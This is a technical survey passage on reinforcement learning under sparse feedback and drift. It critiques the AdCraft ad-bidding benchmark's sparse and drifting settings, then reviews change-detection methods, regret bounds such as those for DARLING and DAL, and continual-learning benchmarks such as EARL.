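N is the average number of auctions, CTR is the click-through rate, and c is the rival's bid. The average value of a click, v, is the conversion rate multiplied by the average revenue per sale. P(c ≤ b) is the probability that the agent's bid, b, wins, and E[c | c ≤ b] is the average price per click when it wins.

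The best bid is therefore v, as long as the budget doesn't run out. A higher bid adds only clicks that cost more than they are worth, and a lower bid gives up profitable clicks. Gomrokchi and colleagues argue that bidding the value of an ad is profitable but not optimal, because a higher bid also brings in more clicks. Their own formula doesn't support this, since the extra clicks lose money.

The best bid does not depend on N or CTR. Doubling the number of searches, for example, doubles the profit at every bid, so the same bid remains best. The best bid can change only if the conversion rate or the revenue per sale changes v.

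### Sparsity and drift

A sale needs an auction, a win, a click and a conversion, so AdCraft can make feedback rare by lowering the number of auctions, the click-through rate or the conversion rate. If a keyword has 16 auctions a day and the agent wins half of them, gets a click on half of its wins and makes a sale on a tenth of its clicks, the agent averages two sales every five days. Some real keywords get less than one search a month.

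The same three quantities can drift. The two rates take a multiplicative random walk and the average number of auctions an additive one:

CTRₜ₊₁ = CTRₜ × (1 + u)

CVRₜ₊₁ = CVRₜ × (1 + u)

Nₜ₊₁ = Nₜ + u × N₀

CVR is the conversion rate, N₀ is the initial average number of auctions, and u is a random number between −η and η, drawn separately for each step and each quantity. AdCraft keeps both rates between 0 and 1 and N at or above 0. The user can choose which keywords drift. In the published experiments with drift, all keywords drift and η is 0.03.

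One step has a standard deviation of 0.03/√3, or 1.7%. Over 60 days, the steps add up to a standard deviation of 1.7% × √60, or about 13%. If a click is worth 80 cents at the start, the best bid typically moves by about 11 cents over the campaign.

The profit available can change much more than the value of a click. If rival bids centre on 55 cents and the value of a click falls from 80 cents to 69, the margin falls from about 25 cents to 14, and the best possible profit falls by 40%.

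The agent sees the day number but isn't told about the drift. The distribution of rival bids stays fixed for the whole run, even when everything else changes. Gomrokchi and colleagues describe weekly, monthly and holiday patterns in real advertising, but the simulated drift is a random walk, which has no such cycles for an agent to learn.

### Profit as a share of the oracle's

AdCraft scores an agent against an oracle that makes the best bid on every keyword every day and has an unlimited budget. Normalized cumulative profit (NCP) does this for the campaign as a whole:

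NCP = total profit on all keywords / oracle's expected profit on all keywords

Average per-keyword normalized cumulative profit (AKNCP) does it for each keyword separately and, despite its name, takes the median:

AKNCP = median over keywords of (profit on the keyword / oracle's expected profit on the keyword)

An agent that bids well on a few valuable keywords and badly on the rest can have a high NCP and a low AKNCP. Neither score can exceed 1 on average, although a lucky run can score higher, and neither has a fixed lower limit. Gomrokchi and colleagues use the median because a few keywords with very negative scores would otherwise dominate.

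To find the oracle's profit, AdCraft draws 2,048 rival bids for each keyword and uses them to estimate the profit of every bid from $0.01 to $3.00. When the best expected profit is zero or less, AdCraft divides the agent's profit by 1 instead, so the keyword's score is that profit in dollars.

### The experiments

All the experiments simulate 60-day campaigns with 100 keywords. The first tests a rule-based bidder that comes with AdCraft. It starts at 10 cents on each keyword and raises its bid by 3 cents a day until it gets a click. It then estimates the conversion rate and the revenue per sale, and multiplies them to get the value of a click. The more clicks it has received, the more often it bids this estimate instead of continuing to raise its bid. Until it has made a sale, it uses $1 as the revenue per sale.

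Gomrokchi and colleagues ran this bidder on a grid of settings, each with a fixed number of auctions and a fixed conversion rate, and reported the median score over 16 random seeds. The bidder makes money where feedback is frequent and fails where it is sparse, with a narrow band in between where the result depends on the seed. They call the boundary a phase transition. The published grids show every score below −1 as −1, so readers can't tell how large the losses are in the failing region.

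The AdCraft paper then trained PPO, TD3 and A2C in one setting on each side of the boundary. Each keyword averaged 128 auctions a day with a conversion rate of 0.8 in the dense setting, and 16 auctions a day with a conversion rate of 0.1 in the sparse setting. Each agent trained for about a million steps, or more than 16,000 campaigns, with five seeds. A live advertiser would need about 2,700 years to collect as much daily data.

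A2C and TD3 beat PPO. TD3 did best on NCP, and A2C did best on AKNCP when feedback was sparse. Gomrokchi and colleagues suggest that TD3 concentrates on the most profitable keywords, while A2C covers a wider range of keywords. They attribute PPO's poor results partly to a mixture of on-policy and off-policy elements, although PPO is an on-policy method.

The published settings suggest a simpler reason. PPO's network had two layers of 32 units, compared with 256 and 256 for A2C and 400 and 300 for TD3. With 100 keywords, each observation contains 502 numbers and each action contains 101, so PPO had to represent the whole campaign with only 32 units per layer. It also used a different optimiser and a learning rate one-tenth that of the other two. The experiment therefore doesn't show which type of algorithm suits sparse advertising.

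The last experiment added drift to the dense setting. Gomrokchi and colleagues report that the agents' performance fell by three orders of magnitude, and they take this as evidence that non-stationarity is a major obstacle for deep reinforcement learning. AdCraft can also simulate a setting that is both sparse and drifting, but they didn't train any deep agents there and ran only the rule-based bidder, as a timing test.

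### Rare feedback or worthless ads?

In the sparse setting, feedback is rarer and the ads are worth much less. In the published parameters, average revenue per sale is at most $1.50 for any keyword, so a click is worth at most 15 cents at a conversion rate of 0.1. Rival bids centre on at least 30 cents, and on 55 cents for a mid-range keyword. An agent can make money only when a rival bids far below its usual level, which is rare.

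The next table compares the two settings for a keyword whose other parameters have middle values: a click-through rate of 0.5, revenue of $1 per sale, and rival bids centred on 55 cents with a scale equal to 15% of that amount.

| | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions per day | 128 | 16 |
| Conversion rate | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Value of a click, and so the best bid | $0.80 | $0.10 |
| Share of auctions won at that bid | 98% | 0.2% |
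| Expected clicks in 60 days | about 3,700 | about 1 |
| Expected sales in 60 days | about 3,000 | 0.09 |
| Expected profit in 60 days | $968 | $0.04 |

The best possible bidder would make about one sale on the sparse keyword every eleven campaigns. Its profit there would be about 23,000 times lower than on the dense keyword. Fewer auctions account for a factor of eight, and the lower value of a click accounts for the rest. Averaged over the published ranges, the best expected profit for a campaign of 100 keywords is about $95,000 in the dense setting and about $15 in the sparse one.

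An agent that bids one cent on everything in the sparse setting scores close to 0, and it is hard to do much better. With these parameters, an agent mainly has to learn to stop bidding, although Gomrokchi and colleagues describe the setting as potentially lucrative.

Dividing by such small numbers also makes the scores unstable. An agent that bids 55 cents on the middle keyword in the sparse setting wins half the auctions and loses about $88 over the campaign, six times what the oracle would earn on all 100 keywords. Its score for that keyword is −88/0.04, or about −2,100.

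That score depends on a rough estimate of the oracle's profit. Only about four of the 2,048 sampled rival bids would be 10 cents or lower, and the estimated profit comes entirely from those four. If the scale of the rival bids were 10% of their centre instead of 15%, about three in four samples of 2,048 bids would contain no bid that low. In those samples, the estimated profit would be zero, AdCraft would divide by 1, and almost the same loss would score about −90. AKNCP uses the median keyword, which protects it from a few extreme scores, but most keywords have this problem in the sparse setting.

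The rule-based bidder's failures at the lower conversion rates in its grid have the same two possible causes, because lower conversion rates reduce both the feedback and the value of the ads. Below a conversion rate of 0.2, no keyword in the published ranges has a click worth more than the centre of its rival bids.

The other two sources of sparsity, the number of auctions and the click-through rate, allow a cleaner test because changing either one scales the profit of every bid equally and so leaves the best bid unchanged. Gomrokchi and colleagues also varied these two in a grid, but only for the rule-based bidder, not the deep agents. Another option is to lower the conversion rate to 0.1 and raise the revenue per sale eightfold. A click on the middle keyword would still be worth 80 cents, but the agent would make one-eighth as many sales, so any drop in score would come from rarer feedback.

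### Can a 3% random walk explain a thousandfold fall?

Drift of this size should hardly hurt a competent bidder. For example, a bidder might start at 80 cents on the middle keyword in the dense setting and never change its bid. If the conversion rate has fallen by 13% by day 60, the best bid is 69 cents. The bidder is overpaying for the few clicks that cost between 69 and 80 cents, but it still earns 98% of what the best bid would. Keywords with thinner margins lose a larger share of their profit, but they contribute little to the total.

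Overbidding is also cheap in the dense setting, because the winner pays the rival's bid. With a large enough budget, a bidder that bid $3 on every keyword every day would win nearly every auction. By the published ranges, it would have an NCP of about 0.64 and an AKNCP typically above 0.9, without learning anything. With 60 days of drift, both scores would stay about the same, because the rates go up about as often as they go down and the oracle's profit changes with them.

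A fall of three orders of magnitude therefore needs another explanation, possibly that the drift never restarted. Gomrokchi and colleagues don't say whether the parameters return to their initial values at the start of each campaign, and neither does the README of the public code repository, Mikata-Project's *AdCraft*. Farama's *Env*, the documentation for the Gymnasium interface that AdCraft follows, defines a reset as returning the environment to an initial state. This suggests that the drift restarts, but a simulator can still carry hidden parameters over from one episode to the next.

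If the walk restarts, every campaign begins with the same rates, which then drift about 13% from their starting values. The agent sees the same kind of drift thousands of times, and stored data from early campaigns stays as useful as data from late ones.

If it doesn't restart, the rates collapse. A 3% fall followed by a 3% rise leaves a rate slightly lower than it started, and these losses build up. A typical rate would halve about every 4,600 days, or 77 campaigns, and after 100,000 days it would be less than a millionth of its starting value. A million training steps, even split between ten parallel copies, would then take place mostly in a market with no clicks or sales. The agent would learn almost nothing useful, which could produce a fall of the reported size when it was tested on fresh keywords.

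Training could also have failed for other reasons, such as settings that didn't suit the noisier task. Gomrokchi and colleagues kept each algorithm's settings the same in all experiments. They also used only five seeds, though noise between seeds is unlikely to make an average score a thousand times smaller.

A ratio also describes the change poorly, because 0 means no profit and scores can be negative. Falling from 0.5 to 0.0005 and falling from 0.001 to 0.000001 are both thousandfold drops, but only the first is a large loss. A fixed-bid control would have shown how much of the loss the drift could explain. AdCraft already provides the stationary version of the task and the oracle's score, so the control would have taken little extra work.

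### Rivals that don't react

Su, Huo and colleagues (2024) object in *AuctionNet* that AdCraft draws rivals' bids from a distribution, which misses much of how competing advertisers affect one another. If an agent in AdCraft doubles its bid and wins every auction for a month, its rivals don't react, whereas real competitors might bid more, run out of money or move to other keywords. By default, each keyword also has only one rival, which represents the highest competing bid.

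*AuctionNet*, built by researchers at Peking University and Alibaba, has 48 competing agents instead. The agents have separate budgets, use different bidding algorithms, and adjust their bids as results come in. A generative model trained on data from Alibaba's advertising platform produces the opportunities to show an ad, and their number changes over the day. The winner again pays roughly the second-highest bid, but several ads can appear at once, in positions that differ in value.

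Trained rivals make *AuctionNet*'s market more realistic but harder to control, because they may no longer be competent when users change the setting. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026) ran a smaller version and had to retrain all 48 rivals to keep them competitive under the new traffic. It then tested its method in the role of each rival in turn. An oracle is also much harder to define in such a market, because the best bid depends on how the others respond. In AdCraft, anyone can calculate the best bid from the parameters, and doing so reveals the problems with its sparse setting.

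Gomrokchi and colleagues list the sampled rivals among AdCraft's limitations and suggest adding multiple agents. They also note that real campaigns may have thousands of keywords, and that AdCraft leaves out the design of the ad and its landing page, both of which affect conversion rates. AdCraft spreads its auctions evenly over the day, and an ad's position on the page makes no difference. They scored agents only on separate 60-day campaigns, but acknowledge that a real advertiser would need an agent that keeps learning for much longer.

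## Why drift is harder to follow when observations are few

An agent that estimates a drifting quantity, such as the share of clicks that lead to a sale, faces the trade-off described earlier between a long, stale memory and a short, noisy one. When feedback is rare, a short memory contains almost no data, so the agent may be unable to follow a drift that it could easily follow with more frequent feedback.

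### How long the memory should be

Suppose that m observations arrive each day, each with a standard deviation of σ, and that the true average takes a random step every day with a standard deviation of s. If the agent averages the last W days, its expected squared error is about

σ²/(mW) + s²W/3

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is staleness, which grows with it. The 1/3 comes from the fact that a recent step is missing from almost the whole window, while an older one is missing only from the oldest results. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the best window:

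W = (σ/s) × √(3/m)

Doubling the speed of the drift halves the best window length, while making observations a quarter as frequent doubles it.

The table applies the formula to the conversion rates in AdCraft's dense and sparse settings, where each rate moves by about 1.7% a day. It assumes the agent wins every auction.

| | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Clicks per day | 64 | 8 |
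| Best window | 6 days | 106 days |
| Typical error, as a share of the rate | 3.5% | 15% |

In the sparse setting, the best window is longer than the 60-day campaign. An agent that knew the starting rate and never updated it would typically be off by 13% at the end, slightly less than the lowest error a window allows. Giving recent days more weight would lower the tracking error by only about 7%.

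If the average moves steadily in one direction by δ a day, the window lags by δW/2, and the best length is

W = (2σ²/(mδ²))^(1/3)

With one-eighth as many observations, both the best window and the error at that window double.

### How many clicks reveal a change

Instead of forgetting at a fixed rate, an agent can keep all its data until it detects a change. The formula for the number of random seeds also works here, with clicks in place of training runs. A click either leads to a sale or doesn't, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the conversion rate. To detect an absolute change of d, with a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real change, the agent needs about

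n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

clicks before the change and the same number after it.

Over 60 days, AdCraft's random walk typically moves a rate by 13.4% of its value. For a rate of 0.8, that is a change of 0.107, which takes about 220 clicks both before and after the change to detect. For a rate of 0.1, it is a change of only 0.0134, which takes about 8,000 clicks on each side. At 64 clicks a day, the agent needs about three and a half days on each side to detect the first change. At 8 clicks a day, it needs 1,000 days on each side to detect the second, or about five and a half years in all.

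Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes the rate stays constant on each side of a single change. Over 1,000 days, the random walk would typically move the rate by about 55%, so there would be no constant "before" rate to measure. The clicks are also expensive, since an agent that won every auction on the mid-range keyword in the sparse setting would lose about $3.60 a day.

### When feedback is out of date on arrival

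AdCraft's reports arrive before the next bid, but a real sale can come weeks after the click. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) describes an extreme case in which every result arrives D rounds late and the environment changes abruptly every D rounds. Each result arrives after the rules that produced it have changed, so the agent can't learn anything useful from it. In the worst case, the agent loses D after each of the T/D changes, for a total loss of T over T rounds.

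They show that a faster signal can restore learning. In their model, each round has three steps:

1. The agent picks one of K actions.
2. It immediately sees one of S possible signals. The probability of signal s after action a is p_t(s | a), and these probabilities change abruptly Γ times during the run.
3. After D rounds, it receives the reward, whose average θ_s depends only on the signal.

The expected reward of an action is therefore

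ρ_t(a) = p_t(1 | a)θ₁ + p_t(2 | a)θ₂ + … + p_t(S | a)θ_S

For example, a service might recommend books, see at once whether a user downloads one, and find out much later whether the user read it. A book's popularity may change from week to week, but in the model, the chance that a user reads a downloaded book stays the same. The action can affect the reward only through the signal.

The NSD-UCRL2 algorithm estimates the changing signal probabilities from a sliding window of recent data, and the fixed rewards from all the data that has arrived. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward that is still plausible given both estimates.

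In the worst case, an algorithm that ignores the signals has a regret of at least about √(K(Γ + 1)T) + (Γ + 1)D, up to a maximum of T, so the delay D adds to its regret again after each of the Γ changes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main terms in the regret bound for NSD-UCRL2, which uses the signals, are T^(2/3)(ΓKS)^(1/3) + SD. This bound doesn't multiply D by the number of changes, but it grows with the number of possible signals, S, which appears in both terms.

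Vernade and colleagues tested the algorithm on a task with four actions, three signals and 8,000 rounds. The best action gave an average reward of 0.70 per round, and the others gave 0.42, 0.34 and 0.28. The actions swapped roles at rounds 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, so a different one became the best each time. They tried delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds and averaged the results over 50 runs.

The comparison included UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible average, and a version of UCB with a sliding window. NSD-UCRL2 and a Bayesian variant of it beat both at every delay. One of several oracles in the comparison knew when the changes happened but ignored the signals, and it failed to learn when the delay was long. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, it had to choose blindly for half of every 2,000-round segment. Random choices lose 0.265 a round in this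 task, so it would lose about 1,060 in the blind periods alone, half of what an agent would lose by choosing at random for the whole run.

The results also depended on the window length. NSD-UCRL2 never settled on the best action with a window of 400 rounds, and data from before each change made the results erratic with windows of more than 1,000, so Vernade and colleagues used 800. Their estimate of the ideal length, 1,243 rounds, doesn't match their theorem, which gives about 440 before logarithmic factors.

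Another experiment deliberately broke the model's main assumption by making the signal random and the reward depend directly on the action in a share α of rounds. With a delay of 500 rounds, NSD-UCRL2 still clearly beat both versions of UCB when α was small. When α reached 0.5, none of the algorithms solved the task.

Clicks are the natural fast signal in advertising, but they only help track drift in the click-through rate. In AdCraft, the conversion rate drifts too. The best bid depends on the conversion rate and not on the click-through rate, so clicks contain no information about how the best bid is changing.

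Vernade and colleagues thought it would be straightforward to show that existing change-detection algorithms come close to the lower bound when feedback is delayed. Three years later, *Delayed Bandits* (2023) still listed such a guarantee as future work.

### How much change a learner can keep up with

Theorists measure change by the variation budget, which adds up how far the task moves over the run:

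Δ = dist(M₁, M₂) + dist(M₂, M₃) + … + dist(M_{K−1}, M_K)

M_k is the MDP in episode k. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* measures the distance between MDPs by the largest change in any reward or transition probability. The budget limits how low any agent can keep its dynamic regret, which is the agent's total shortfall against the best policy for each moment.

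*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves such a limit for linear bandits, in which the average reward is a weighted sum of d features of the action. The proof constructs a task that is as hard as the budget B allows:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of L rounds and set new weights at the start of each block.
2. Make the good actions better than the bad ones by so little that L noisy rewards barely reveal which is which. The agent then loses about d√L in every block.
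3. With T/L blocks, the total loss is dT/√L, so shorter blocks are worse for the agent.
4. Shorter blocks also need more and larger changes, which add up to about dT/L^(3/2). The budget therefore requires blocks of at least (dT/B)^(2/3) rounds.

Putting this block length into the total loss gives a dynamic regret of at least about

d^(2/3) × B^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The average loss per round is then proportional to the cube root of B/T, so it halves only if the environment drifts eight times more slowly.

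The same argument applies when the agent sees only a random share q of its rewards. The difference that can go undetected in each block is then 1/√q times as large, and the final bound grows by a factor of (1/q)^(1/3). With one-eighth of the rewards, the unavoidable loss doubles, which matches the result for the sliding window under steady drift.

For MDPs with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in total, *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves that some task forces every algorithm to have a regret of at least about

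S^(1/3) × A^(1/3) × Δ^(1/3) × H^(2/3) × T^(2/3)

In the hard case behind this bound, only the transitions change, so an agent can suffer the full loss even when the rewards stay fixed.

When the rules switch abruptly N times and stay constant in between, the agent can do better because it has many episodes to learn each set of rules. *DARLING* proves a lower bound of about √(SAH³NT), where T counts episodes. Its algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors if the changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every state often enough. RestartQ-UCB, an earlier algorithm that discards its data on a schedule, has a bound that grows as T^(2/3) and requires N in advance.

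All these results assume that the agent sees a reward after every step. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) also assumes that the agent learns the rewards of the actions it didn't take and that the transitions never change. Wang and colleagues derive a bound for AES, their method for adjusting how random an agent's choices are. The bound's main term grows only as √(ΔT), which is 10,000 when Δ is 100 and T is 1,000,000, compared with about 46,000 for Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the main term assumes that the agent can calculate the exact value of every action under the current rules. A separate term covers the errors of learning from experience.

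None of these bounds applies to a simulator that both drifts and gives only total rewards. The results on segment feedback apply to total rewards, but only when the rules don't change.

The variation budget is also a crude measure of difficulty. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) points out that two environments with similar total change can differ greatly in how hard they are to follow. It treats total change, how sharply the drift speeds up or reverses, and how often two actions nearly tie as separate quantities. For example, the can-collecting robot's β could slide once from 0.9 to 0.7, or swing ten times between 0.85 and 0.87, for a total movement of 0.2 in both cases. The slide changes the best action once, and ignoring it eventually loses a lot of reward. The swings cross the tie at 0.86 every time, so the best action keeps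 changing, but choosing the wrong one loses almost no reward.

### Detecting changes and starting again

The DARLING algorithm can be wrapped around any learner built for fixed rules. It works as follows:

1. In most episodes, it runs the learner as usual.
2. At fixed intervals, it runs a probing episode with random actions and doesn't pass the data to the learner.
3. It stores the probing data in separate histories, one for the reward of every combination of state, action and step, and others for where each combination leads.
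4. It tests each history for a change in the average. If it finds one, it resets the learner and clears all the histories.

To test a history of n results between 0 and 1, the algorithm tries every way of splitting it into t earlier and n − t later results, and calculates

t × kl(μ_before, μ_all) + (n − t) × kl(μ_after, μ_all)

The μ values are the averages of the two parts and of the whole history, and kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). The score is high when two separate averages fit the data much better than one. In the experiments, the alarm went off when any split scored above ln(n^(3/2)/δ), with δ set to 1 divided by the square root of the number of episodes.

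This threshold is strict because the algorithm tests after every new result and must avoid false alarms throughout the run. In the advertising example, at a conversion rate of 0.8, the test would need roughly 900 clicks on each side of the change instead of 220. At a rate of 0.1, it would need about 45,000 instead of 8,000. Detecting even a jump in reward from 0 to 1 takes at least 14 results in one history.

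The experiments lasted 50,000 episodes and covered five small tasks and five with linear structure. In the abrupt versions, there were about 9, 76 or 660 changes on average, at random times. Other versions drifted gradually. Three of the small tasks were:

- FourRoom, a grid of four rooms with two goals worth 1 and 0.25, which swap values.
- NRoom, the chain of five rooms described earlier. The far reward falls from 1 to 0.6 and the near one rises from 0.1 to 1, then they switch back.
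- Forked RiverSwim, which has two branches with a reward at the end of each. One is worth 1 and the other 0.95, and they swap. Moving forward succeeds only 35% of the time.

DARLING had the highest total reward on all ten tasks, under both abrupt changes and drift. On the small tasks, it was compared with MASTER and two versions of RestartQ-UCB, one of which doesn't need to know how much the environment changes. MASTER looks for changes indirectly, by checking whether the learner does worse than its guarantee allows. *DARLING* calculates that MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its test could signal a change, and also reports an error in the proof of MASTER's guarantee.

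However, DARLING's published probing schedule leaves very little data for detecting changes. The next table shows values calculated from the schedule's formula, up to the first alarm.

| Task | Reward histories | One probing episode every | Probing episodes in the run | Reward results from probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourRoom | 1,600 | 1,309 episodes | 39 | 390 |
| NRoom | 6,048 | 674 episodes | 75 | 1,350 |
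| Forked RiverSwim | 396 | 2,631 episodes | 20 | 240 |

The average history gets less than one result, but the test needs at least 14. In the fastest-changing version, NRoom would also change about nine times between probing episodes.

Forked RiverSwim has a worse problem, because random actions hardly ever reach the part that changes. An agent that starts at the fork and acts at random collects a reward at the end of a branch about once in 370 episodes, so with 20 probing episodes, about 19 runs in 20 would collect no such reward while probing. The changes would also matter little, since an agent that always chose the same branch would lose at most 5% of the reward at the end.

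By this arithmetic, DARLING would almost never have restarted on these tasks, and its lead would come mostly from the learner inside it. This would not hold if the experiments also tested data from the learner's own episodes, which the published algorithm doesn't do. The paper also notes that almost all of its experiments violate the conditions for its guarantee, including the condition that random actions reach every state.

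*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* describes a blind spot in which the agent's actions never reach the changed part of the environment, so more of the same data can't help. The problem is milder when the agent visits that part rarely. It can then collect evidence of the change, but doing so may take longer than the run lasts.

A missed change also affects later learning, because the algorithm keeps mixing data from before and after the change. Most guarantees for algorithms that detect changes and restart avoid this problem by assuming that every change is large enough to find. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) drops this assumption and includes missed and late detections in its measure of the loss incurred while learning.

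### The same method in bandits

A bandit has no states to reach, so the agent can test any action at any time. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, tested a bandit version of the method, called DAL. It cycles through a small set of actions chosen so that a change in the rewards should show up in at least one of them. For example, if the agent picks 3 of 12 items at a time and sees a result for each, four actions cover every item. In the experiments with a finite set of actions, DAL also monitored the learner's own results, which often revealed a change sooner.

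The experiments compared DAL with other methods, including ones that gradually forget old data, ones that restart on a schedule, and MASTER, on eleven synthetic benchmarks of 50,000 rounds each, with 15 runs per setting. DAL had lower regret than the other methods across the benchmarks. Its advantage was largest when changes were far apart, and it shrank when changes were frequent because DAL missed more of them.

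In a separate experiment on a linear bandit with ten features and an average of 9.3 changes, a version of the detector that relied only on the test actions, taking turns among them, detected 5.1 changes after an average delay of 1,624 rounds. A rule that tested actions more often when they showed signs of change detected 6.3 and cut the delay to 1,030 rounds, but its regret was about the same, at 3,083 compared with 3,055 for taking turns. In runs of a million rounds, the same rule cut the delay from 7,482 to 3,288 rounds and the regret by 13%. Earlier detection therefore helps more when the agent has time to use it before the next change.

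Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested DAL on random-walk drift against WeightUCB, which gives old data less weight. WeightUCB was given the amount the environment varied in each run, and DAL was not. With the slowest drift, WeightUCB's regret was still 7.3 times DAL's in one type of bandit and 3.4 times in another, which had yes-or-no rewards. With faster drift, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three types tested. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that slow drift is hidden by noise, so the recent past looks stationary and discarding data is wasteful. The same reasoning leads to a long window when σ/s is large.

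### Exploring more when predictions fail

AES sets the randomness of the agent's choices by a trade-off much like the one for memory length. If ξ is how far the best policy has just moved and λ is the strength of the randomness, the loss in each round is at most about

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. With too little randomness, the agent clings to an outdated policy. With too much, it wastes steps when nothing is changing. The best λ is proportional to √ξ, so a drift four times as fast calls for twice as much randomness. The agent can't observe ξ, so AES uses the size of the agent's largest errors in predicting value.

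Wang and colleagues found that AES sped up recovery from abrupt changes for the other three algorithms as well as for SAC. PPO's average recovery time, for example, fell from 12.12% to 8.43% of training. Some of the gain in reward came from better learning in general, though. On the simulated walking robots, AES raised SAC's score from 0.67 to 0.87 under abrupt changes, but also from 1.00 to 1.24 in the unchanging task. That 24% improvement would by itself lift 0.67 to 0.83. Adaptation clearly mattered more for SQL on a second set of simulated robots, where AES raised the score from 0.39 to 0.66 under abrupt changes and only from 0.76 to 0.81 without them.

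The standard walking tasks give a reward at every step, so a change in the robot's body soon produces prediction errors. In a task like Forked RiverSwim, where almost every reward is zero, the errors would stay small until the agent happened to collect a reward that had changed. Until then, AES would have no signal to increase exploration, even though the agent would need it most.

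## Benchmarks for agents that keep learning

Restarting after a change, as DARLING does, discards everything the agent has learned, including what is still true. A robot that loses a leg, for example, does not need to relearn which way is forward. Benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning test whether an agent can keep such knowledge while it continues to learn. They have no separate training phase, so performance at every step counts toward the agent's score. They present either a sequence of tasks or a single world that never resets, and some also make rewards rare.

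Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, reviewed 19 existing benchmarks and asked whether each one meets three conditions:

- Task-free: the agent gets no label for its current task and no signal when the task changes.
- Non-episodic: nothing returns the world to a starting state or erases the effects of earlier actions.
- Online: the agent keeps learning while it acts.

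An announced task boundary is a notification, like those in NS-Gym, and it tells the agent when to protect what it has just learned.

### One task after another

Continual World is a sequence of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a window or turning off a tap. The agent trains on each task for a fixed number of steps, and the scene resets after every episode. At each switch, the agent receives the identity of the new task. Some agents use this to select a separate output layer for each task, so that learning later tasks doesn't overwrite the layers for earlier ones.

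CORA builds its sequences from Atari games, other video games and simulated household chores. Observations and actions have the same format throughout a sequence, so one network can handle every task in it. Meinert and colleagues note that one of CORA's learning methods works without being told the boundaries between tasks, while others rely on them.

Switching between Atari games changes the picture, the rules and the scoring all at once, so a fall in performance has several possible causes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) introduces Continual Bench, in which a button, a door, a window, a tap, a peg and a block all stay on one table, and 26 numbers describe the whole scene. A task switch changes the reward function but not the physics, so an agent's model of how the objects move stays correct from one task to the next.

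Tomilin, Boogaard and colleagues (2026) report in *MEAL* that most papers on continual reinforcement learning use sequences of only 3 to 10 tasks, because simulators that run on ordinary processors are too slow for more. Continual World's ten tasks take about 100 hours on an eight-core machine, so 150 tasks at the same rate would take about two months. *CRoSS* (2026) reaches 150 tasks by making each one simple. A robot learns which objects it may drive into, and combining 5 colours, 6 symbols and 5 shapes gives 150 objects. An easier version shrinks the camera image, so that the difficulty comes mainly from the number of tasks.

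### One world that never ends

Jelly Bean World is a grid world that the simulator generates as the agent explores, and the agent sees only its surroundings. Meinert and colleagues describe an experiment by Anand and Precup in which the rewards for different items reverse on a fixed schedule, without announcement, and later return to their earlier values. The experiment meets all three conditions, but its score is the rate of reward, which can't distinguish an agent that remembers the old preferences from one that relearns them quickly.

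AgarCL, the environment in *The Cell Must Go On*, is based on the online game Agar.io, in which a player steers a cell that grows by eating and can itself be eaten. If the agent's cell dies, the agent gets a new one and the same game continues, with no task boundaries. The researchers tested DQN, PPO and SAC in the full game, then tried PPO with a recurrent network and with three methods for preserving a network's ability to learn. None of these variants performed strongly. A low score in the full game has too many possible causes, so the accompanying mini-games each isolate one difficulty.

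Skyfall AI's MORPHEUS simulates business operations. According to GMagazine, the effects of past decisions accumulate and shape later conditions, and any fixed policy eventually stops being the best one. For example, a warehouse manager who orders too much stock in March would have less room in April. According to *Beyond the Next Word*, a page by Skyfall investor NextView, the platform works without explicit task labels and starts with goods entering and leaving a warehouse.

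A world without episodes also makes late rewards harder to learn from. RUDDER, for example, trains its predictor on finished episodes whose total reward is known. Meinert and colleagues point out that a never-ending world has no marker for when an outcome is complete or how far back to assign credit for it. They found no demonstration of a single agent that both remembers over long periods and correctly assigns credit for late rewards in such a world.

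### Practising without a reset button

A robot learning to close a door needs someone to open it again after every success. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the EARL benchmark to test agents when this help is rare. Ordinary simulators reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, while EARL resets every 100,000 to 400,000, which would correspond to a person intervening every few hours or days. The rules never change, so there are no changes to signal to the agent. The simulator gives the agent its goal.

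Three of EARL's six tasks give a reward only at the goal and provide a few demonstrations. The table shows the final policies' scores on these three tasks when tested from the normal starting positions. A perfect score is 1.

| Learning method | Put mug on coaster | Close door | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner, few resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FBRL: also learns to return to the start | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
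| R3L: also learns to seek unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL: builds its own sequence of practice problems | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Standard learner, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The special methods solve the mug and door tasks but not the peg task, where the peg tends to get stuck around the goal box. On the other three tasks, none of them matched the learner with frequent resets. Sharma and colleagues say that R3L beat that learner on the task of walking around a pen, but they report scores of −186 for R3L and −42 for the learner with resets.

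EARL also measures the average reward during training, and the results can differ from those of the final test. On the door task, the standard learner earned more per step than FBRL (0.37 against 0.33), although its final policy never closed the door in the test. Sharma and colleagues explain that such a learner has an incentive to reach the goal and stay there. A robot that keeps a floor clean should be judged on the whole period, while one that practises before being sold should be judged on the final test.

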